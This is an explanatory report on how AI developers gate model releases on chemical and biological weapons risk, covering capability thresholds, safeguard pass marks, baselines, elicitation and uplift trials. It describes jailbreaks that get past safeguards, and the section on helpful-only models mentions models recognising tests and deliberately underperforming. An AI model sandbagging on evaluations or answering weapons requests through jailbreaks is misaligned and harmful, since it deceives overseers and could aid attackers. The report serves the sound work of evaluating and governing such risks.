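# Safeguards that bring an AI model's dangerous capabilities below release thresholds

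## What a release gate is and what it asks

A release gate is a rule that an AI developer may release a new model only if the model's assessed risk, with safeguards in place, is below the developer's stated threshold. Developers apply these gates to a few severe harms, mainly the use of a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In 2023, the largest AI companies began publishing policies that contain this rule. Since 2025, several of them have released models that they could not have released under their policies without safeguards.

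Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's consumer assistant Meta AI, is a recent case. Before release, Meta tested a version with most of its refusals removed on 15 tasks that would normally hold up someone trying to make a chemical weapon. On ten of them, its answers earned at least half the points on an expert marking scheme, which Meta labels "possibly enabling". Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, and rated it "high risk". The company then added safeguards and tested the assistant again, and it refused 99.4% of the requests in Meta's own test set on chemical agents. Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model to the public, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026.

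### What the model could do, and what risk is left

A developer applying the gate must determine what a person could do with the model without safeguards, and how much risk remains with safeguards in place. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats these as two thresholds applied in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks the abilities that could enable extreme harm in a model without further safeguards. The second, a threshold for acceptable deployment, determines whether a model with those abilities can be released once the safeguards are on. Crossing the capability threshold therefore triggers more work but does not by itself forbid release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* likewise allows the release of a high-risk model only if mitigations bring its risk down to that of a "moderate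 or lower" model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A described path to harm, with a kind of actor, the actor's resources and the steps needed | A small group with little training uses a model to get through complex laboratory work |
| Uplift | The increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model, compared with other available means | A novice would succeed 5 times in 10,000 with search engines and textbooks, and 25 times with the model (invented figures) |
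| Unsafeguarded model | The model with its refusals and filters removed or suppressed | A version trained to answer every request, which the developer keeps for testing |
| Safeguard | A measure that stops users from getting dangerous help | A second model reads each answer and blocks the harmful ones |
| Jailbreak | An input that makes a safeguarded model answer what it should refuse | A user gives a false pretext for a forbidden question, and the model answers it |
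| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | A determined user may still find a jailbreak before the developer closes it |

A model can exceed a capability threshold and still pass the release gate, because risk also depends on who can access the model and how. Passing therefore clears the model only for a particular form of release. Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own product and did not release the trained parameters, so it left out tests in which an attacker retrains the model. If Meta had published the parameters, anyone could have tried to remove the refusals, and the same capability results would have called for a different decision.

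"Failing" on capability usually means that the developer could not rule out the danger, and seldom that anyone has shown the model to be dangerous. Meta described its finding this way, and other developers have used nearly the same words. Because doubt is enough to require safeguards under this practice, a developer with weak tests should end up erring on the side of caution.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) compares three levels of risk: the risk if the developer never deploys the model (R₀), the risk from the model without safeguards (R₁), and the risk from the model with safeguards (R₂). Without safeguards, the model adds a risk of R₁ − R₀. The model passes if the risk it adds with safeguards, R₂ − R₀, stays below a threshold T. In the invented example from the table, the model without safeguards raises a novice's chance of success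 from 5 in 10,000 to 25, an addition of 20. Safeguards that cut the chance to 6 in 10,000 would leave an addition of 1, which the developer would compare with T. In practice, few developers calculate any of this. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk estimates in the field are mostly qualitative and that the numbers that do exist often come from expert judgement.

### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

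A developer can argue in two ways that a release is safe. The first is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot give meaningful help with causing harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual version, which claims that the system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. All the evidence comes from capability tests, so the argument is only as good as the testers' efforts to draw out what the model can do. The paper also predicts that this argument will stop working if capabilities keep growing, because systems will eventually cross the thresholds. Developers will then have to make the second argument, by showing that nobody can use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

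A developer making a safeguards argument accepts that the model has a dangerous capability but claims that users cannot get it to help them cause harm. Clymer and colleagues work through an example in which a hypothetical developer's tests have already confirmed meaningful uplift, so the developer cannot use the inability argument. Instead, it tries to show that the assistant with safeguards is about as risky as a less capable model would be without them.

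That claim depends on several things that capability tests don't measure. The harmful requests in the test set have to resemble the ones real attackers would send. The red team, which the developer pays to try to get past the safeguards, has to be more competent on average than the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues assume those attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A red team skilled enough to stand in for them might provide little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a well-funded group of specialists.

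A finding that a model lacks some ability stays roughly true of that model, although better tools may later reveal more of what it can do. An argument that relies on safeguards can weaken faster, because attackers keep trying, share what works and grow in number after launch. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps attacking its own safeguards during deployment, and repairs them or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the threshold.

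Some developers make a relative version of the inability argument. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" because its contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models that anyone can download, run and change. An attacker who already has equally good help does gain little from one more source. But the baseline rises with each release, and many increases that are each too small to count add up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

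Meta could have made a similar argument about Muse Spark. The strongest open-weight model in its tests reached the "possibly enabling" level on 8 of the 15 chemical tasks and 9 of the 16 biological tasks, while Muse Spark reached it on 10 and 8, respectively. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk. Its framework covers outcomes that attackers without general-purpose AI could not bring about with existing tools, so an outcome still counts even if an equally capable rival model exists.

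### Why chemical and biological weapons are the main case

Developers reserve release gates for harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Chemical and biological weapons can cause harm on that scale, and the worry is that a model might give a small, poorly funded group an ability that only a few well-resourced organisations have had. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, though Magic's and G42's name only biological ones.

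Policies often group biological and chemical weapons together, but they differ in ways that matter to an assessor. Some pathogens multiply and pass from person to person, so the harm can spread far beyond the place of release. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the damage depends on how much the attacker makes and delivers. The outcomes in Meta's framework partly follow this difference. Meta includes both kinds of weapon where low-skilled actors obtain medium-impact weapons and where skilled actors obtain high-impact ones, but lists only biological weapons under "novel capabilities". An earlier version, which METR quotes, also limited the high-impact category to biological weapons.

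Chemical and biological weapons also require different materials and skills. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, discusses a model that had proposed known chemical warfare agents. Making them takes expertise, specialised equipment and controlled precursors (ingredients whose sale the authorities restrict), which according to the review are far beyond most non-state actors. Controlling the supply of chemicals is therefore a large part of the defence. The comparable check in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA, and much of the difficulty lies in laboratory techniques that people usually learn only by practice. Models have begun to supply some of this practical knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting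 virology protocols.

There is less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Evaluators have paid chemistry less attention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta's general science tests for Muse Spark were mostly biological, and the company expected the results to carry over to chemistry. That is a reasonable guess, but anyone judging a finding about chemical risk should check how much of it comes from chemical tests.

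### Knowledge is one barrier among several

Even with a model that answered every question perfectly, an attacker would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures without being caught. Some experts think these obstacles still stop most novices. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI agrees that access to laboratories and materials is a barrier but adds that such barriers "are not absolute".

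Both views can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a novice has independent chances of 10% of acquiring the knowledge, 5% of getting the materials and 10% of carrying out the work. The chance of success is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 in 10,000. If a model raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 50% and changes nothing else, the chance of success rises to 25 in 10,000. That is five times higher, but still low because of the other barriers. These are the invented figures from the table; nobody has measured the real ones. A model that also helps with planning, purchasing or failed experiments would raise the other two chances, which is why Meta tested operational tasks alongside the scientific ones.

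A high score on a knowledge test provides limited evidence because it covers only part of one of the three factors in the same calculation. *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that accuracy on its multiple-choice chemistry test does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

### From the first policies to the first gated releases

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Axios reported in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that the company would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before mitigations and once after. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigation, which is the release gate in its present two-part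 form. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They voluntarily promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to deploy a model only if residual risk would stay below them, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy it at all. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which stated conditions for halting a deployment. California had by then passed a law requiring large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework.

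For the first year and a half, the rule's safeguards requirement rarely applied, because developers could still argue that their models fell below the capability thresholds. That changed in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with heightened safeguards against weapons-related use. By July 2026, the rule was also being applied to cybersecurity. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a model that might have reached "high risk" in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Meta released it after adding mitigations in both domains.

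### The order of the work

Each step of an assessment uses the result of the one before it.

1. The developer sets the risk threshold and the pass mark, which is the evidence its safeguards must produce. Doing this before testing makes it harder to fit the standard to the results.
2. Testers measure what the unsafeguarded model can do in the threat scenarios.
3. If they cannot rule out substantial uplift, the developer chooses safeguards, some trained into the model and others placed around it.
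4. A red team attacks the safeguarded system.
5. Analysts turn the test results into an estimate of residual risk and set out the argument for it.
6. Named decision-makers compare the estimate with the threshold, and approve the release, limit it or refuse it.
7. After release the developer watches for new jailbreaks, new capabilities and changes in how people reach the model, and reopens the assessment when one of them undermines the finding.

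## Setting the risk threshold and the pass mark for safeguards

A release policy contains a capability threshold for the model without safeguards and a separate pass mark for the safeguards. OpenAI's capability threshold, for instance, concerns how much a model could help a novice make a known weapon. Meta's published pass mark for biology concerns how often the safeguarded model refuses or answers safely. A model could be far above the capability threshold and still meet the pass mark once safeguards are added.

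The risk threshold is the most residual risk a developer will accept. Developers cannot measure residual risk directly, so they also set a pass mark, which is a judgement about which test results would show that the risk is below the threshold. If nobody can explain why a given refusal rate would keep the risk that low, meeting the pass mark is weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated the model on a single scale before and after mitigation, so it had no separate pass mark for safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI gave up what it called "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and began assessing each safeguard on its own. A model that refuses plain questions will score close to zero on a capability test, even if anyone with a jailbreak can still get the full answers.

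### Where four developers set the capability threshold

The table compares version 2 of Meta's framework, OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Developer | Capability threshold for known weapons | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "High": deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario | Safeguards that are "defined, implemented and validated" and reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
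| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google | "Critical capability level": uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Residual risk at "an acceptable level", with a safety case |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Protections at least as strong as those Anthropic introduced in May 2025 |

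The policies differ on whom a model must help to reach a risk threshold. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. Meta also counts help to skilled, well-resourced groups that want to produce a known high-impact agent. A model that helped only trained chemists could therefore be high risk under Meta's policy but fall below OpenAI's High threshold.

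None of the four policies gives a test score at which a model crosses the chemical or biological threshold. Meta does give one for cybersecurity: a model stays at "moderate or lower" if its success rate within ten attempts is below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges. For chemistry and biology, Meta compares results where it can with a level of performance that would remove an existing bottleneck, such as that of domain experts. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then considers all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the actual threshold. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach the critical level before its next full assessment.

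OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, with no separate threshold for chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry could cross the threshold without those tests revealing it.

Meta and OpenAI also have a higher risk level that restricts development as well as release. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta calls a model "critical" if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if the model could "uniquely enable" such a scenario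 once deployed and safeguards cannot reduce the risk.

In April 2026, Google added a "tracked capability level" below its main threshold, the critical level. It covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". These models need an assessment of residual risk, while models at the critical level also need a safety case.

### What the safeguards have to achieve

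The policies are less specific about how good the safeguards must be. Before releasing a high-risk model, Meta wants "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards are robust enough against attacks. OpenAI asks whether its Safety Advisory Group is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models offer and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. A small private release can therefore pass with weaker safeguards than a public one.

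Testers cannot directly check a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but OpenAI's framework describes how to make it testable. OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. It then chooses safeguards against each, and gives every safeguard a measurement method and an "efficacy threshold". The framework includes examples of measurements but no numerical thresholds. In the table below, the safeguards and measurements follow OpenAI's examples, and the pass marks are invented.

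| How harm could happen | Safeguard | Measurement | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks plainly for dangerous help | Training the model to refuse | Share of harmful test requests that get a safe response | At least 98% |
| A user finds a jailbreak | Training the model against jailbreaks | What a red team achieves with a given amount of time and money | No universal jailbreak in 500 hours |
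| The model answers a harmful request | Automated monitoring with human review | Share of harmful conversations that reviewers catch | At least 95% within a day |
| A banned user comes back | Identity checks | Number of new accounts a red team can open undetected | None in 50 attempts |

Separate pass marks are useful because a strong result on one test can otherwise hide a weak result on another. If the developer tested only plain requests, it could approve an assistant that refused all of them but complied with the first jailbreak attempt.

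### How Anthropic changed its rule

Anthropic originally promised, and was still promising in May 2025, not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Each capability threshold required a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The relevant level here is ASL-3, whose deployment rules mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

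The first version of ASL-3 listed specific safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced much of that detail with a description of the result it wanted. Safeguards on publicly available systems had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required access controls combined with monitoring. Anthropic (2026) said that it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and had done so alone at a reasonable cost.

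Version 3, published in February 2026, divides the old rule in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation ones. The other part recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it.

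The first part amounts to a pass mark based on Anthropic's own past performance. An outsider with access to both generations of classifier could check it more easily than whether a level of risk is "acceptable". However, the pass mark does not rise as models improve. Classifiers that left little risk on a 2025 model might leave more on a later one, because each successful jailbreak would give the attacker better help.

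Version 3 also dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old promise would have attracted more public scrutiny. Their concern was tempered because they already thought a pause unlikely, and because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. Their view of the revision improved as they studied it, largely because Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports that estimate overall risk and explain its decisions to proceed.

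Later updates have kept this structure. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause even where the policy did not require it. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon to cover models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, where the weapon's effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

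### Meta's published figures

Meta's framework sets a numerical pass mark for one biological test, BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests, and to at least 40% "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio". On a test of 500 requests, a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 100 plain requests and to 300 under attack.

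Meta's framework does not specify whether the 40% figure applies to each attack separately or to all the attacks together. If it applies separately, each attack must leave 200 of the 500 requests with safe responses. But an attacker can try several attacks, and different ones may defeat different refusals. If each attack leaves a random 40% of requests safe, only about 80 requests withstand both of two attacks, and about 32 withstand all of three. On the stricter reading, the same 200 requests must withstand every attack in the set.

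Another gap is that a set of "typical" attacks might include neither state-of-the-art techniques nor retraining of the model. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta assumes that attackers on a closed product will use state-of-the-art techniques, and for an open-weight release it also considers attackers who retrain the model. Meta describes its work on state-of-the-art attacks partly as continuing research, and promises to list and justify the attacks it used for each release. That list is the first thing to check when judging a result of 40%.

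Neither figure translates directly into risk. Suppose someone needs answers to ten questions, asks each once, and has the same independent chance of a refusal each time. If the model refuses 80% of requests, the chance of getting all ten answers is about one in ten million. Under an attack that lowers refusals to 40%, the chance rises to 0.6%. If any one of the ten answers would be enough, the chance is 89% even without an attack. Real users can also rephrase a question and try again, so the first two estimates are probably too low. The developer therefore needs a threat scenario to judge how much protection a refusal rate provides.

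A developer also has to allow for chance in the measurement. If the 500 requests are a random sample of what attackers might ask, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The developer should decide before testing whether the measured rate or the lower end of its margin of error has to reach the pass mark. A known target can also distort training. Meta withholds certain tests from the teams that train its models, to reduce the risk that a model does well only on the test.

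Meta calls the BioTIER figures an illustrative example and may raise them when a model's abilities or the form of release increase the risk. It does not explain why it chose 80% and 40%. Muse Spark refused nearly all the requests in Meta's chemical test set, but the framework's chemical and biological section gives no equivalent pass mark for chemistry to compare that result with.

### A fixed baseline or a moving one

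Uplift is an increase over what people could do by other means, so a policy has to define that baseline. Several developers set their capability thresholds against a fixed baseline, which stays the same as new models are released. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A marginal baseline is instead the world on the day of release, including every rival's model.

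The choice of baseline can reverse a release decision. Suppose a novice had a 5 in 10,000 chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and would have a 12 in 10,000 chance with a new safeguarded model and no other AI. The model adds 7 in 10,000 over the fixed baseline. If rivals' models have already raised the novice's chance to 20 in 10,000, and the new model would raise it to 21, it adds only 1 in 10,000 over the marginal baseline. A developer that accepts an addition of no more than 2 in 10,000 would block the release under the fixed baseline and approve it under the marginal one.

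The argument for a marginal baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives legitimate users of a useful tool. Google argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

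Measuring against a fixed baseline captures the whole increase in danger. It also prevents two developers from each using the other's model as an excuse to release their own. Under the marginal rule in the example, ten more developers could each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000, and every release would pass. This risk creep would raise the novice's chance from 20 to 30 in 10,000. Williams and Freund also argue that a developer that may proceed only when its marginal contribution is small has an incentive to understate that contribution.

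The developers use both baselines at different steps. They measure capability against a fixed starting point, then take rivals' models into account when they decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A model can therefore count as dangerous at the first step and as adding little risk at the second.

OpenAI has set conditions for this second step. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements once it has rigorously confirmed the facts. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

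These conditions would prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a rival's, but they would allow it to lower them almost to the rival's level. If the rival had published an open-weight model with no effective safeguards, being "more protective" would require very little. The condition about overall risk would then be the main limit, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it.

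Google is more permissive than OpenAI. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, and it attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to that argument.

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic can also rely on a comparison with rivals when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though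 it might not delay a release to do so.

Anthropic's earlier policies show how exceptions of this kind can widen. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed loosening if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Assessors can make this drift easier to see by reporting the increase over both baselines, since the increase over the fixed baseline will keep rising while the marginal one stays small.

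### Why the required assurance remains vague

Words such as "sufficiently", "strong" and "acceptable" leave it unclear how certain a developer has to be. A model that gives safe responses to 85% of plain requests and 45% under attack would meet Meta's illustrative figures. Two reasonable assessors could still disagree about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and the policy's wording would not show which of them was right. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation".

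Vague standards matter more when developers judge themselves. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. They also point out that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards that its earlier policy reserved for more dangerous models. A critic who suspects that a release fell short has no stated figure to cite.

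The developers argue for flexibility partly from experience. Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

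Detailed requirements can also go out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid", and had already dropped some fixed testing methods because new research could make them outdated. OpenAI presents its examples of safeguards as illustrative and says that many of the techniques need more research. A strict rule may also discourage candour. According to Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's reasoning, a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

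These are good reasons to keep tests and controls flexible, but weaker reasons for leaving the tolerated risk unstated. None of the four policies gives that risk as a probability. A developer can wait until the tests for a particular release are ready and, before running them, record which results would stop the release. Even Meta's framework offers no figure for chemistry, so without this record a later reviewer could not tell whether the developer chose its chemistry standard before or after seeing the results.

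## Measuring what the model can do with its safeguards off

Testers remove a model's refusals before they measure its capabilities, because many tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that refuses 60 questions out of 100 and answers the other 40 correctly scores 40%, and so does a model that tries all 100 and gets 60 wrong. The first model may have been able to answer many of the questions it refused.

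### Helpful-only models

Developers usually deal with this by training a helpful-only model, which answers all requests and stays inside the company. Anthropic used one to test Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model. Refusals tended to lower the model's scores in expert sessions, uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several results from an earlier helpful-only version.

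Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. A helpful-only model can also be less capable than the released model. On one set of virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, did better than their helpful-only counterparts. Testers can guard against these problems by running both versions, counting refusals separately and using the higher score.

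A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that models' awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe". The warning comes from its analysis of misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), not weapons. But deliberate failure on a weapons test would look just like inability, so testers would find it harder to spot than a refusal. They can check for it by comparing the model's scores with its scores on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

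### Elicitation

A model may still perform below its ability after its refusals are removed, so testers should give it whatever a determined user would have. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, it provided search and research tools for knowledge tests and specialised tools for longer tasks, and in most tests it let the model reason at length before answering. Testers also studied the model's failures and rewrote their prompts to address them. If users will be able to retrain the model, either through a fine-tuning service or because the developer publishes its parameters, testers should retrain it too.

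OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes similar methods for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI still calls its results a "lower bound", because better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more ability. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. When SecureBio, an organisation that writes biosecurity tests, was partway through its assessment, the product changed and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through searches and code. On the affected questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model.

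Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that completes a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. On a test of unusual biological knowledge, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 attempts at each question averaged 0.81. Anthropic relied on the lower figure because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. The higher figure would be more relevant to a task where the attacker could check each result.

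A model with web access may find a test's answers online and get a high score without showing that it can solve new problems. OpenAI once reported 43% for o3 on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and the figure fell after OpenAI did more to exclude such answers. But attackers can use the web too, so a test without browsing may understate the help they would get. Developers can address both problems by reporting results with and without browsing.

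### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. The most common is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Amazon used both sets in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) and found scores typical of frontier models. These tests make models easy to compare, and a low score from a model that tried to answer is good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence of dangerous capability, since picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing a procedure that works. *Beam Model Technical Report* compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, which leaves little room for refusals but gives the model no chance to reason or use tools.

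Troubleshooting tests are closer to practical work. The model reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and has to say how to fix it, which takes knowledge that people normally pick up in the laboratory. Testers often compare the model with human experts, and whether it does better can depend on the test and on which expert baseline they use. ChatGPT agent scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on one test with open-ended questions. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, it beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%, but not the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%.

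These tests also saturate, meaning models score too high for the results to help a developer decide. Anthropic's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems using images, was the average expert score of 22.1%. By May 2025, even Anthropic's previous model had passed it. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had just updated the test software, and under the old version Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so a gap of a few points on this test is almost no evidence of which model is more dangerous.

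### Expert-written tasks and expert sessions

Longer tasks focus on the steps that usually stop an attacker. Anthropic has two such tasks in virology that require a model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. For Claude Opus 4, a score below 50% counted as evidence that the model was under the capability threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was over. A score in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Mythos 5.1 later scored 81% and 87%, though Anthropic may have calculated the two models' scores differently.

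A good result on such a task shows that the model can combine many pieces of knowledge, but the grader judges a written plan that nobody tries out. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test about getting round a control on biological supplies because its grading may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. Human graders can be unreliable too. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 and its predecessor on 18, and Anthropic attributed much of the variation in this test to the grading.

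In expert sessions, specialists question the model for hours or days and judge how much it could help an attacker. Developers call this "expert red teaming", although the aim is to measure the model's abilities, not to get past its safeguards. Deloitte staff spent three days testing Claude Opus 4 and found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people.

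OpenAI had seven experts each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. On average, they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. It still gave some wrong details that could make a person with moderate experience lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

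Experts can follow up on an answer and notice errors that a fixed test would miss. Because of that skill, an expert session may overstate what a beginner could achieve. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice usually caught its mistakes, while others kept working from them.

Experts also disagree about what counts as help. Anthropic had them rate Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, while another gave it a 0. Each expert rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the disagreement. With so few experts, a developer should publish each rating and the reasons for it, because an average can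 hide the disagreement. Here the average is 2, a rating none of the three chose.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves what people can do. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and graders compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

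Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 tested planning by giving participants up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory.

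| Trial | Participants | Control group | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 to 10 per group | Basic internet resources | Score on a written plan | 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% without (2.53 times as high) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (no significant difference) |

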